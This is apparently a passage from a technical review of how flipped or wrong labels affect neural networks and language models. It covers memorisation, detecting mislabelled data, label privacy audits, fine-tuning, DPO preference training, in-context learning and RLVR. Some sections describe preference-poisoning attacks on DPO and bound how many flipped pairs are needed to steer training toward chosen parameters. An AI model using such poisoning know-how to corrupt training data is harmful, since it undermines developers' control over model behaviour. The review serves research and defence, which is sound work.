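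| Random flips | 20% | 90.6% | 98.1% |
| Human errors | 40% | 72.1% | 89.1% |
| Random flips | 58% | 48.1% | 94.7% |

Removing the same number of randomly chosen examples changed accuracy by less than two points, so the wrong labels caused the damage. A network that simply copied the label of the most similar training image would have scored roughly 80%, 60% and 42%. The real networks did better, but only slightly with 58% random flips. In the next experiment, by contrast, the wrong labels had almost no effect on new inputs.

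### Memorised wrong sums

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, examined what happens inside a language model when it gives a memorised wrong answer. They trained small models from scratch on two tasks after making 5% of the training answers wrong.

The first task was to add two numbers between 1,000 and 4,999, with 40,000 sums for training and 10,000 for validation. Each planted answer differed from the correct one in every digit, so that ordinary addition could not produce any part of it. For example, the planted answer for 3012 + 2473 was 7143 instead of 5485.

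The second task used invented facts about people, such as "Adam is mentored by Drew" and "Drew has a crush on Helen", and questions that combine two facts, such as who the crush of Adam's mentor is. The ordinary way to answer is to find Drew, whom Du and colleagues call the bridge entity, and then Helen. For the planted errors, they replaced the final person with a random one but kept the separate facts correct.

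In the addition task, the model first learned to add. By training step 4,000, it gave correct answers to almost all the sums with wrong training labels, although it had never seen the correct answers to those sums. It began to give the wrong labels as answers only after step 5,000. By the end of training, it reproduced nearly all the training labels, both correct and wrong, and correctly answered nearly all the new sums in the validation set. The models in the second task followed a similar course, although they never answered all the questions with wrong labels correctly before they began to memorise.

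#### Does the model still work out the right answer?

Du and colleagues found that, in the addition task, the model computed much of the correct answer to a corrupted sum before replacing it with the memorised one, rather than simply looking the memorised answer up. They applied the model's own final output step to earlier layers, one at a time, and looked at the first digit. For the corrupted sums, an intermediate layer gave the correct digit about half the time and the planted one about 10% of the time. At the final layer, the figures were about 0% and 100%.

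For the questions about people, simple linear classifiers were trained to read the correct answer from each of the model's layers. One of these classifiers found it for more than 30% of the corrupted questions, compared with 5% by chance.

Information can be present in a model without affecting its output, so Du and colleagues also removed the directions in the model's internal state from which a linear classifier could identify the bridge entity. They then put the altered state back and recorded the probability of the final answer. As controls, they removed a random direction or the average bridge direction. Removing the directions that identified the bridge entity substantially lowered the probability of memorised wrong answers, especially at an early layer. The model was therefore using the bridge entity, "Drew", to recall a wrong answer that it could have linked directly to the question.

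But the model can't have used only the bridge entity. With 20 people in each group and 20 relations for each step, about twenty different questions share both a bridge entity and a second relation. On average, only one of the twenty has a planted answer, so the model needs something else from the question to distinguish it. The intervention result fits this, since removing the bridge entity harmed memorised answers less than it harmed correct answers to new questions.

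Du and colleagues also disabled attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between words. For questions about people, disabling any of the important heads badly damaged correct reasoning but only mildly damaged memorised answers. In the addition task, two heads that read the first digits of both numbers mattered most for correct sums, while two that read the second digits mattered little. For memorised answers, the two pairs mattered about equally. The researchers conclude that the model spreads each memory over several parts of the input and the intermediate results, so losing one part doesn't erase it.

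Du and colleagues then looked for what changes in the model when it memorises a wrong answer. For 3536 + 4028, the correct sum is 7564 and the planted answer was 6108. The most influential neuron was normally active for sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. Its activation for this sum fell from 2.07 to 0.18 after the model memorised the planted answer. Its responses to other sums stayed much the same, though they became somewhat less regular. When the researchers replaced the activations of such neurons with those from the earlier model, the memorised answers largely disappeared, while performance on new sums barely changed.

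This explains how a model can store exceptions with little loss of general ability, at least in small models with few wrong labels. Results were similar with 2% and 10% wrong labels and with a larger language model trained from scratch on addition. But the task and model size matter. A four-layer model got only 68% of new questions about people right when 10% of the training answers were wrong. Some networks also memorise for a long time before they learn the general rule. The experiments covered models that answer immediately, so a model that writes out its reasoning may behave differently.

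### Random flips and human errors

An artificially flipped label may affect a trained model more than an annotator's mistake does. Kaiser, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) measured how much each example affects the trained parameters in *Laplace Sample Information*. They trained a model with and without the example and described each result by a normal distribution centred on the trained parameters, with a spread based on the curvature of the loss. Their measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions, which is large if removing the example moves the parameters far relative to their spread.

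Each retraining involved only a small classifier on features from a fixed network, which made thousands of retrainings practical. In a check on 400 CIFAR-10 images, the resulting ranking closely matched one from retraining a full but still small network.

They then randomly flipped 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and in a collection of children's chest X-rays. The flipped examples had much higher scores on average, and some had higher scores than any correctly labelled example. Human labelling errors also had higher scores than correct labels, but the difference was smaller. An annotator is more likely to label a brown dog on grass as a deer than as an aeroplane, and "deer" conflicts less with the other training images. An experimenter who simulates careless annotation with random flips will therefore tend to overestimate how much each mistake changes the model.

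A contradictory label also matters more than a meaningless example. When Kaiser and colleagues added filler text with random labels to a set of film reviews, the filler got intermediate scores, below those of real reviews with flipped labels. High scores don't always indicate errors. In the original CIFAR-10, close-up photographs of ostriches had some of the highest scores among the birds.

Kaiser and colleagues also split CIFAR-10 into thirds by score and trained networks on each third separately. The middle third gave the best test accuracy, and the third with the most typical images gave slightly lower accuracy. With a full network, the highest-scoring third gave the lowest accuracy. These results only partly fit Feldman's argument. Unusual examples can help a model that has already been trained on common ones, but they are a poor training set by themselves.

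### Recovering wrong labels from a finished model

Once a model has fitted its wrong labels, its predictions agree with them and its loss on them is small. Estimates of an example's influence on itself, which found planted errors in spam filters, also lose much of their power because they depend on the size of the example's gradient. Li and colleagues use the gradient's pattern instead:

1. For each training example, compute the gradient of its loss for a chosen part of the network. Take absolute values and divide them by their sum. The result records which parameters the example would change, but not by how much.
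2. Average these patterns over all examples with the same label to get a typical pattern for each class.
3. Find the other class whose typical pattern is most similar to the example's, and recompute the example's pattern with that class as its label.
4. Flag the example if the new label fits better than the old one.

The pattern depends on both the image and the label. If an image of a cat is labelled "dog", it activates the parts of the network that respond to cats, but the error signal is that of a dog, so the combination resembles neither class. Changing the label back to "cat" makes the activations and the error signal agree.

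On the CIFAR-10 images with 40% human labelling errors, this method found 72% of the wrong labels after the network had fitted 99% of them, and 97% of the labels it flagged were wrong. Flagging labels that disagreed with the network's predictions found only 1% of the wrong ones. Given a random wrong label and a random right one, the method ranked the wrong one as more suspicious 96.5% of the time, compared with 75.7% when ranking by loss. It also suggested the correct replacement for most wrong labels whose true class was known.

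The share of flagged labels underestimates the share of errors. In this case, the method flagged 29% of the labels, but 39% were wrong. On CIFAR-100 with human labels, it found only 45% of the errors, and it did worst when annotators had confused closely related classes, such as two kinds of tree. It was also much weaker on text. Across nine experiments with language models, it ranked the wrong label as more suspicious 72% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. This was still better than any other score that used only the finished model.

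Anyone who kept a copy of the network from early in training doesn't need the method. After two passes over the same images, the loss alone ranked wrong labels correctly 98% of the time, because the network had not yet memorised them. A finished network also may not store the true label of each example. The method compares the example with averages over many others, so the true class may come from the network's general knowledge of cats and dogs, much as the small language models kept a general ability to add.

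### Label differential privacy

Memorisation is a privacy risk when labels are confidential. An advertiser may know which people saw an advertisement, for example, but must not reveal which of them bought the product. Label differential privacy limits how much any single label can change the outcome of training. A training procedure $M$ satisfies it with parameters $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ if

$$\Pr[M(D) \in A] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in A] + \delta$$

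for every pair of training sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one label, and every set $A$ of possible trained models. Ordinary differential privacy makes the same promise for whole examples. If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, the label has no effect at all. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0$, flipping it can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 2.72.

This also limits the flip score. If a model trained with the original label predicts "dog" for a photograph with probability 0.01, then at $\varepsilon = 1$ that probability can be at most 0.027 after the flip. The largest possible rise at this $\varepsilon$ is 0.46, from 0.27 to 0.73. In the invented cat example, where the probability rose from 0.01 to 0.95, $\varepsilon$ would have to be at least 4.6.

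The simplest way to get this guarantee is randomised response. With two classes, the owner of the data flips each label with probability $1/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$ before training, which is 27% for $\varepsilon = 1$ and 4.7% for $\varepsilon = 3$. Even if the network memorises every label it receives, anyone who extracts a label from it can't be sure that it is the true one.

Another approach limits the length of each example's gradient and adds random noise to the sum of the gradients before each training update. The limit restricts how much a mislabelled example with a very large gradient can contribute to an update. This method protects the whole example, not just its label.

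Feldman's argument implies that such limits reduce accuracy, particularly for rare groups, because the model can no longer memorise an example that is the only one of its kind. He cites an experiment in which private training lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers.

### Audits with mislabelled examples

A proof of privacy covers an algorithm, but the program that implements it may contain mistakes. An audit checks the program by trying to find out from trained models whether a particular example, called a canary, was in the training data. Mislabelled images are common canaries because a model rarely predicts the wrong label unless it has seen it. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) describes the general procedure:

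1. Toss a coin to decide whether to include the canary, then train a model.
2. Compute a score for how strongly the model suggests that the canary was there. The loss on the canary is one possible basis.
3. Repeat this many times, guess the result of each coin toss from the score, and count the errors.
4. Convert the error rates into a lower bound on $\varepsilon$.

An audit of label privacy can instead use the coin to choose between two labels for the same input, which makes each pair of runs a small label-flipping experiment.

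*Canaries in the Bank* (2026) derives the last step from the definition of differential privacy. If the auditor correctly detects the canary at a rate of TPR and reports it wrongly at a rate of FPR, then

$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{\mathrm{TPR} - \delta}{\mathrm{FPR}}$$

A second bound of the same form uses the runs in which the auditor guesses that the canary was absent. Because the rates come from a limited number of runs, the auditor has to use a cautious lower limit for TPR and upper limit for FPR. If an auditor guesses correctly in all of 100 runs with the canary and 100 runs without it, the 95% limits are about 0.97 and 0.03, which with $\delta = 0$ gives a lower bound of about 3.5 on $\varepsilon$. Even with a perfect attack, the auditor would need more runs to establish a higher bound.

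Auditors can save computation by putting many canaries into one training run and tossing a separate coin for each. According to *PrivacyGuard* (2025), when $\delta = 0$ the number of correct guesses is then at best distributed like the number of heads from tossing a biased coin once per canary, where the probability of heads is $e^{\varepsilon}/(e^{\varepsilon}+1)$. At $\varepsilon = 1$ this probability is about 73.1%, so an auditor with 1,000 canaries could expect at most about 731 correct guesses, with a standard deviation of 14. A result of 780 would be strong evidence that the claimed $\varepsilon$ was too low.

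A low result is much harder to interpret, since it may only mean that the attack was weak. *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy* (2025) tests a way of auditing label privacy without planting canaries. On CIFAR-10 and on Criteo, a collection of online advertising records, its results were similar to those of a canary-based attack. Both methods gave estimates far below the theoretical $\varepsilon$, especially when the theoretical value was large. The paper gives three reasons for the gap: the attacks had access only to the finished model and not to the gradients during training, the theoretical value is an upper bound that may be loose, and converting guesses to $\varepsilon$ loses some information.

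An audit's result also depends on the choice of canary. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) adjusts the canaries by computing how changes to them would affect the audit after training. At larger values of $\varepsilon$, these canaries gave higher lower bounds than random or mislabelled images, in some comparisons several times higher. The improvement was less consistent at $\varepsilon = 1$. An audit that uses ordinary mislabelled images can therefore miss much of what a model reveals about its training data.

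## How strongly do language models depend on the labels in fine-tuning data, preference pairs and prompts?

Most of the models discussed so far had learned nothing about their task before they were trained on the labels. A language model, however, has already learned much of what it needs for later tasks during pretraining, a first stage of training on an enormous amount of text.

Labels for language models take several forms. In supervised fine-tuning, the label is the response that the model should give to a prompt, such as "positive" for a restaurant review or the French translation of a sentence. In preference training, the input is a prompt with two responses, and the label records which one somebody preferred. A prompt can also contain a few worked examples. In that case, the label is the answer shown with each example, and the model does not train on it.

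Pretraining makes the effect of flips harder to interpret. If a classifier trained from scratch stays accurate when 30% of its labels are wrong, it must have learned the pattern from the other 70%. A pretrained model may have already learned the pattern during pretraining and needed the labels only to learn which words to answer with. It can learn that from wrong labels about as well as from correct ones, since even a favourable review labelled "negative" shows that the answer should be "positive" or "negative".

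Flipping every label helps show how much a model learned from the labels and how much it already knew. With two classes, the flipped labels still follow a consistent rule, so a model that relied only on them would reverse all its predictions, and an accuracy of 90% would become 10%. Only the prompt experiments below include this test, because the fine-tuning and preference experiments stop at 40% flips.

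### Wrong answers in fine-tuning data

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) tests GPT-2 (124 million parameters), Qwen2 (0.5 billion) and Llama-2 (7 billion), all small and old by current standards. The models learned to classify reviews as positive or negative (10,000 examples), answer questions about a passage (10,000) and translate English into French (20,000).

The researchers flipped a review by reversing its label, a question by replacing its correct answer with the answer to a different question, and a translation by replacing it with an unrelated French sentence. The table gives accuracy for reviews, word overlap with the correct answer (F1) for questions, and overlap with a reference translation (BLEU) for translations. All three scores range from 0 to 100, and the test data contained no flipped examples.

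| Task | Model | Before fine-tuning | No flips | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | GPT-2 | 0.1 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
| Reviews | Qwen2 | 70.0 | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| Reviews | Llama-2 | 1.1 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |
| Questions | GPT-2 | 8.1 | 35.5 | 33.7 | 32.6 | 31.6 |
| Questions | Qwen2 | 41.0 | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 |
| Questions | Llama-2 | 20.0 | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 |
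| Translation | GPT-2 | 0.3 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Translation | Qwen2 | 18.3 | 44.8 | 43.5 | 42.4 | 42.7 |
| Translation | Llama-2 | 16.6 | 52.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 50.4 |

The first column of scores is a poor measure of how well the models could already classify reviews. Random guessing would get half of them right, so GPT-2 and Llama-2, which scored 0.1% and 1.1%, must have hardly ever answered with one of the two expected words. Some of their improvement from fine-tuning therefore came from learning the answer format. Qwen2's result is more worrying. It did use the expected words before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning on data with 40% of the labels flipped lowered its accuracy from 70% to 58%.

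The two larger models lost almost no translation quality, which fits the earlier arithmetic on random flips. When 40% of review labels are reversed, the correct label leads by only 60 to 40. When 40% of translations are replaced with unrelated sentences, the wrong answers are all different, so none is nearly as common as the correct one. However, Qwen2 lost 18 points with wrong answers to questions, where the same reasoning would lead us to expect a small loss. Jiao and colleagues' planted facts, where the wrong answers all agreed, show how much more harm consistent errors can do.

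Llama-2's scores don't fall steadily as more labels are flipped. Its accuracy on reviews was higher with 30% flips than with none, and its score on questions was much lower with 30% flips than with 40%. The likely reason is variation between random seeds. When the researchers repeated the review experiment at 40% flips with three more seeds, accuracy was 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%. With the original labels, the same three seeds all gave 94% or slightly more. The flips therefore made training unreliable, and an average over seeds would hide that one run was unharmed while another collapsed. Each figure in the table seems to come from a single run, so the smaller differences mean little.

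It is also unclear how the flipped examples were chosen. An appendix reports that GPT-2 classified 82.3% of the reviews correctly after 40% of the labels were flipped at random, and 75.5% when the flips were selected by estimated influence. The main results also give 75.5%, so the flips there were probably selected by influence, and the same may be true for the other models. If so, the table overstates the harm from careless annotation.

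The paper concludes that wrong labels do more harm than spelling or grammar mistakes in the inputs, which left most scores almost unchanged. But the comparison is uneven, because a flip replaces the whole answer, while the spelling mistakes changed one character in about a tenth of an example's words.

### Changes inside the fine-tuned models

The researchers also compared the internal states of models trained with and without flipped labels, using a similarity score that equals 1 when both models arrange the test inputs in the same way relative to one another. The early layers stayed similar, but the later layers, which contain most of the information about the task, changed much more. The models' attention patterns, which determine how much each word draws on the others, changed only slightly.

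Some of the internal changes did not alter the model's predictions, so test accuracy would not reflect them. With 40% of the review labels flipped, Qwen2's final-layer similarity was 0.26 for reviews whose predictions changed and 0.61 for reviews whose predictions stayed the same.

As a control, the researchers compared models trained on the original labels with different seeds. These models had a similarity of at least 0.89 to each other, but only 0.11 to 0.42 to models trained on flipped labels. The flips therefore changed the models, but not necessarily in a consistent way. Models trained on the same flipped labels had accuracies ranging from 27% to 96%, so they could differ from each other as much as they differ from the original models. Comparing them with one another would show whether they do.

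### Preference pairs and DPO

Someone who can't write an ideal response to a prompt can often tell which of two responses is better. Developers therefore collect many such comparisons. In the original form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a separate reward model to predict people's preferences, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

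Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on the pairs directly. It compares the model being trained, $\pi_\theta$, with a fixed copy from before preference training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For a prompt $x$ with preferred response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$, it computes

$$z = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]$$

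and converts this score into a probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ that $y_w$ is the better response. The loss is $-\log p$, and the positive number $\beta$ controls how far the model moves away from the copy. If training has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the other, the bracket is $2\ln 2$, or about 1.39. With $\beta = 0.1$, $z$ is 0.139 and $p$ is 0.53.

Flipping the label swaps the two responses. This changes the sign of $z$, so the probability of the recorded preference becomes $1-p$.

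### How reversing one pair changes the gradient

Let $u$ be the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ minus the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$. Moving the parameters a small step along $u$ makes $y_w$ more likely relative to $y_l$. The gradient of the loss is $-(1-p)\beta u$ with the original label and $p\beta u$ with the flipped one. As in logistic regression, $p$ cancels when we subtract one from the other, so the flip changes the gradient by exactly $\beta u$.

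In a log-linear policy, $u$ is also constant. Such a policy describes each response by a fixed list of numbers, $\psi(x, y)$, and gives it a probability proportional to $\exp(\psi(x,y)^\top\theta)$. The two responses share a normalising constant, which cancels, so $u = \psi(x, y_w) - \psi(x, y_l)$. Yang, Xu and Lai (*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, 2026) use this to prove that reversing one pair shifts its gradient by a vector that does not depend on the parameters. They note that a similar result holds for training a linear reward model.

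An experimenter can therefore compute the gradient shift from flipping each pair before training, and add these shifts to get the total for any set of flips. The effect on the trained model also depends on the curvature of the loss, as in logistic regression, so the effects of many flips may not add up.

The constant shift also gives a lower bound on the number of flips needed to make training end at a particular set of parameters. If the total gradient of the original loss at those parameters has length $G$, the flips must cancel it. When each feature vector has length at most 1, one flip shifts the gradient by at most $2\beta$, so at least $G/(2\beta)$ flips are needed. For $G = 100$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that is 500 flips. Like a certified radius, the bound holds for every choice of flips, but it concerns one particular outcome of training rather than a change in one prediction. It may also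 be far below the number needed, since the shifts rarely all point in the same direction.

As before, flipping a label has $1/(1-p)$ times the first-order effect of removing the pair. At the start of DPO, the model and its reference copy are identical, so $z$ is zero and $p$ is 0.5 for every pair. A flip therefore has twice the effect of a removal on the first update, and the ratio grows for each pair whose preference the model learns.

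In an ordinary language model, $u$ depends on the parameters, because the model computes its own features of a response and training changes the layers that compute them. The shift is still exactly $\beta u$ at every step, but $u$ may point in a different direction at the end of training than at the start. It may also depend on which other labels were flipped, since those affect the parameters too. If fine-tuning barely changes the parameters, the early value of $u$ may be a good approximation of the final one, but checking this requires retraining.

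### Accuracy and win rate under flipped preferences

In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) measured how flipping preference labels affects language models. They chose which pairs to flip based on their content, because annotators are more likely to make mistakes on some pairs than on others. They used a small randomly initialised model to give each pair a flip probability based on features such as response length, then flipped every pair with a probability above 0.8. They adjusted this model to reach the desired flip rate.

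Accuracy is the share of unaltered test pairs for which the trained model favours the preferred response. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which another language model judges the trained model's response to be better than the one from before preference training, with ties counting as half. A win rate below 50% means preference training made the responses worse.

The table gives the results of standard DPO for Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters, on two collections of preference pairs. The "if copied" columns, which aren't from the paper, show the accuracy to expect if the model learned the flips as a rule and reversed its answers for the same share of test pairs. They use the earlier formula $(1-2r)q + r$, where $q$ is the accuracy at zero flips.

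| Flipped | UltraFeedback accuracy | If copied | Win rate | HH_Golden accuracy | If copied | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2 | – | 67.0 | 98.9 | – | 87.0 |
| 10% | 61.8 | 64.6 | 60.1 | 93.5 | 89.1 | 34.1 |
| 20% | 58.6 | 60.9 | 56.4 | 83.5 | 79.3 | 30.0 |
| 30% | 55.4 | 57.3 | 64.7 | 73.3 | 69.6 | 21.1 |
| 40% | 51.9 | 53.6 | 64.4 | 58.6 | 59.8 | 26.9 |

All the measured accuracies are within five points of the predictions. This suggests that the model mostly learned the flipped preferences along with the correct ones, as expected when the flips depend on a pair's content. Random flips at the same rates might have done much less harm. The comparison is rougher for UltraFeedback because the researchers trained on all 61,100 pairs when they flipped none, but on only the 42,400 pairs with a clear difference in quality when they flipped some.

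A model can have high accuracy and a low win rate. With 10% of the labels in HH_Golden flipped, the model still ranked 93.5% of the test pairs correctly, but the judge preferred its responses only about a third of the time. Xu and colleagues attribute the low win rates to overfitting, which they expect to be worse in HH_Golden because its preferred and rejected responses come from distinct distributions. The loss may also contribute because it depends only on the difference between the two responses, so a model can rank them correctly even if both have become less likely and a worse response has become more likely.

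On UltraFeedback, the win rate rose from 56% to 65% when the share of flipped labels increased from 20% to 30%, while accuracy kept falling. With 1,000 comparisons, sampling alone gives a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the choice of test prompts probably doesn't explain the rise. Random variation between training runs easily could. The researchers averaged accuracy over five samples of test pairs, but they don't report repeating the training.

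Larger models did somewhat better on UltraFeedback. Llama-3.1-8B was 73.9% accurate with 20% of the labels flipped and 65.0% accurate with 40% flipped, and Mistral-7B scored about three points lower in both cases. There are no results for these models without flips, but a corrected version of DPO reached about 78% on the flipped data. If the two models would also have reached 78% without flips, copying the flips would have lowered their accuracy to roughly 67% and 56%. Both models scored higher than this, so they may have relied less on the flipped labels, perhaps because of what they learned in pretraining.

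Xu and colleagues propose a corrected version of DPO that estimates a flip probability $\varepsilon$ for each pair and replaces $p$ in the loss with $(1-\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon(1-p)$. A pair with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ has no effect on training, and a pair with a higher value pushes the model towards the response marked as rejected. With 40% of the pairs flipped, Pythia-1B trained this way reached an accuracy of 70.8% on UltraFeedback and 98.8% on HH_Golden. The flipped data therefore still contained enough information to learn the original preferences, but ordinary DPO could not separate that information from the flips.

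However, this test strongly favours the correction, because the flips came from a simple model of the pair's features and the correction fits the same kind of model. The researchers did restrict the correction's model to response length to make the task harder. Real annotators' mistakes may not depend on such features in any simple way. If annotators like long responses, the labels alone may not show whether this is a mistake to correct or a preference to learn.

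### The price of protection

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) uses the constant gradient shift to protect DPO against deliberate flips. The method removes the $K$ pairs whose reversal could shift the gradient most, without trying to identify which pairs were flipped, and trains on the rest. A softer version keeps these $K$ pairs but gives them less weight.

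Many of the removed pairs may be correct and informative, so the researchers separately bound the error from removing pairs, which exists even if all the labels are correct, and the error from flips among the pairs that remain. The guarantee holds only if $K$ is at least the true number of flips. A defender who doesn't know that number must either risk setting $K$ too low for the guarantee to hold or set it high and discard more good data.

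A penalty for moving away from the starting parameters involves a similar tradeoff. It reduces how far the remaining flipped labels can move the model, but also how much the model learns from the correct labels.

The main experiment had 160,000 training pairs, 30% of them with flipped labels. The policy was log-linear, so it scored responses using fixed numerical summaries of their text and did not generate text itself. The researchers measured each trained policy's Kullback-Leibler divergence from a policy trained on the original labels, where lower is better.

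In one test, the flips were concentrated on the kind of pairs that the method removes. The divergence was 0.155 for ordinary DPO, 0.064 with the soft version and 0.018 with full removal. This is close to the best case, since few or none of the flipped labels survived. In a second test, with flips aimed at a particular outcome, adding removal to DPO with the penalty lowered the divergence only from 0.130 to 0.118. In further tests with fewer flips, the method's own error could exceed the damage it prevented.

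Ordinary language models have no such guarantee yet, because their gradient shifts change during training. Yang, Xu and Lai report only preliminary experiments with small non-linear policies.

### Flipped labels in prompts

A language model can often pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, an ability called in-context learning. The prompt might contain eight film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative", and a ninth without a label. Flipping the eight labels requires no retraining, so the model's parameters stay the same. The experiment therefore measures how strongly the model relies on the prompt compared with what it learned in training, not how strongly it depends on the labels in its training data. Without retraining there is also no seed noise, although the choice of examples still affects the results.

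*Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Wei et al., 2023), the best-known study of this kind, gave models 16 examples per class in the prompt and flipped a growing share of the labels. With all the labels flipped, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, averaged over several tasks. It would have scored 9.7% if it had followed the flipped labels as well as the correct ones, so it followed them most of the time. Smaller models hardly changed their answers, and their accuracy often stayed above 50% even with every label flipped.

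In training, accuracy can stay flat as more labels are flipped because the model averages over many labels. Averaging can't help when all the labels are wrong, so a model that still answers correctly when every label in its prompt is wrong must be using something other than those labels.

Wei and colleagues concluded that only large models can override prior knowledge. Their results show that fine-tuning a model to follow instructions also matters. With every label flipped, the accuracy of Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31%, but the accuracy of the fine-tuned versions never fell clearly below 50%.

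Several of the same researchers then tried to undo this effect. In *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Wei, Hou and colleagues, 2023), they fine-tuned the instruction-following models on prompts whose labels were arbitrary symbols, such as "foo" and "bar", so the models had to work out the task from the examples rather than from the meaning of the labels. Afterwards, the share of answers that followed flipped labels rose by 26.5 points for the smallest model and 34 points for the largest, but the average was still not significantly better than guessing.

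### An override rate of exactly zero

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight newer models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight tasks, using at most eight examples per prompt. He reports a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero in every condition and concludes that models of this size can't learn flipped label meanings from a prompt.

The rate is zero by definition when every label is inverted. It counts predictions that match both the true label and the inverted label, and these always differ. For a positive review, a prediction would have to be both "positive" and "negative" to count. Even a model that followed the inverted labels perfectly would have a rate of zero.

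The paper's accuracy figures also show how often answers follow the inverted labels. With two classes, every valid answer that isn't correct does so, which makes the share 100% minus the accuracy. The table gives this share for film reviews, with eight examples in the prompt.

| Model | Accuracy, correct labels | Accuracy, inverted labels | Answers following the inverted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
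| Llama-3.1-8B, pretrained only | 91.9% | 37.4% | 62.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 92.5% | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 90.7% | 55.8% | 44.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.8% | 60.9% | 39.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 52.1% | 47.9% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 84.2% | 66.9% | 33.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 90.7% | 81.6% | 18.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 93.1% | 63.0% | 37.0% |

Inverting the labels had a large effect on most of these models, but none followed the inverted labels consistently. The pretrained Llama-3.1-8B came fairly close on hate speech, where its accuracy was 75.2% with correct labels and 34.6% with inverted ones. It would have scored 24.8% if it had followed the inverted labels as well as the correct ones. The results for news topics support Krishna Kumar's conclusion better. The inversion replaced each of the four topics with the next in a fixed order, and the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B followed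 this rule for 20.8% of the articles, less than the 25% expected from guessing.

The table also shows no consistent effect of model size. The three Gemma models, ordered from 1 to 12 billion parameters, followed the inverted labels 33%, 18% and 37% of the time. Instruction tuning again seemed to make a model less likely to follow inverted labels. When the labels were inverted, the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B was more accurate than the pretrained version on six of the eight tasks.

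Eight examples may have been too few. For the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on film reviews with inverted labels was 83.4% with two examples, 66.4% with four and 37.4% with eight, and it might well have kept falling with more. Wei and colleagues used 32 examples for tasks with two classes. Krishna Kumar's prompts also began with an instruction to classify the sentiment of the review as positive or negative, which contradicts the inverted labels. The experiment can't show whether a model that answers correctly is following this instruction or is unable to learn the labels' new meanings. Repeating it without the instruction and with more examples would help to distinguish the two explanations.

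## Does reinforcement learning on reasoning problems need correct answers?

Supervised fine-tuning trains a language model to reproduce its labels, whereas reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses labels only to grade the model's own solutions. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program called the checker compares each final answer with a reference answer, and training makes the matching solutions more likely. Developers use RLVR to train models to solve maths problems and to write code, though for code, software tests replace the reference answers. For maths, the label is the reference answer, so a label flip replaces it with a wrong answer.

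Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each solution with the model's other solutions to the same problem. A solution gets a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't. Its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training raises the probability of solutions with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative advantage. If two of eight solutions match the reference answer, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the matching solutions have an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58. If all eight match, or none do, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A wrong reference answer therefore affects training directly only if the model produces that same wrong answer, whereas fine-tuning trains the model toward every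 wrong label.

### Three ways to corrupt the reward

Researchers have reported both that RLVR tolerates bad rewards and that bad data ruins it, but these reports often describe different experiments. Some experiments flip the checker's verdicts at random. Others assign rewards regardless of the answer, for example by tossing a coin for each solution. Others use a working checker but give it wrong reference answers.

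Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 12, and the model writes eight solutions. Four end in 12, three in 15 and one in 9. The table shows the average reward for each answer.

| Source of the reward | 12 (correct) | 15 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reference | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct reference, 10% of verdicts flipped at random | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wrong reference, 15 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
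| Wrong reference, 4,711 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With random flips, the correct answer still earns the most reward on average. When a coin toss decides the reward, all answers earn the same on average. When the reference is 15, that wrong answer earns the reward every time the problem comes up, and the correct solutions get the same negative advantage as the one ending in 9. When the reference is 4,711, no solution matches it, so the problem contributes nothing to training.

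### Learning follows the sign of J

A checker's true-positive rate is the share of correct solutions it accepts, and its false-positive rate is the share of wrong solutions it accepts. The difference between them is

$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

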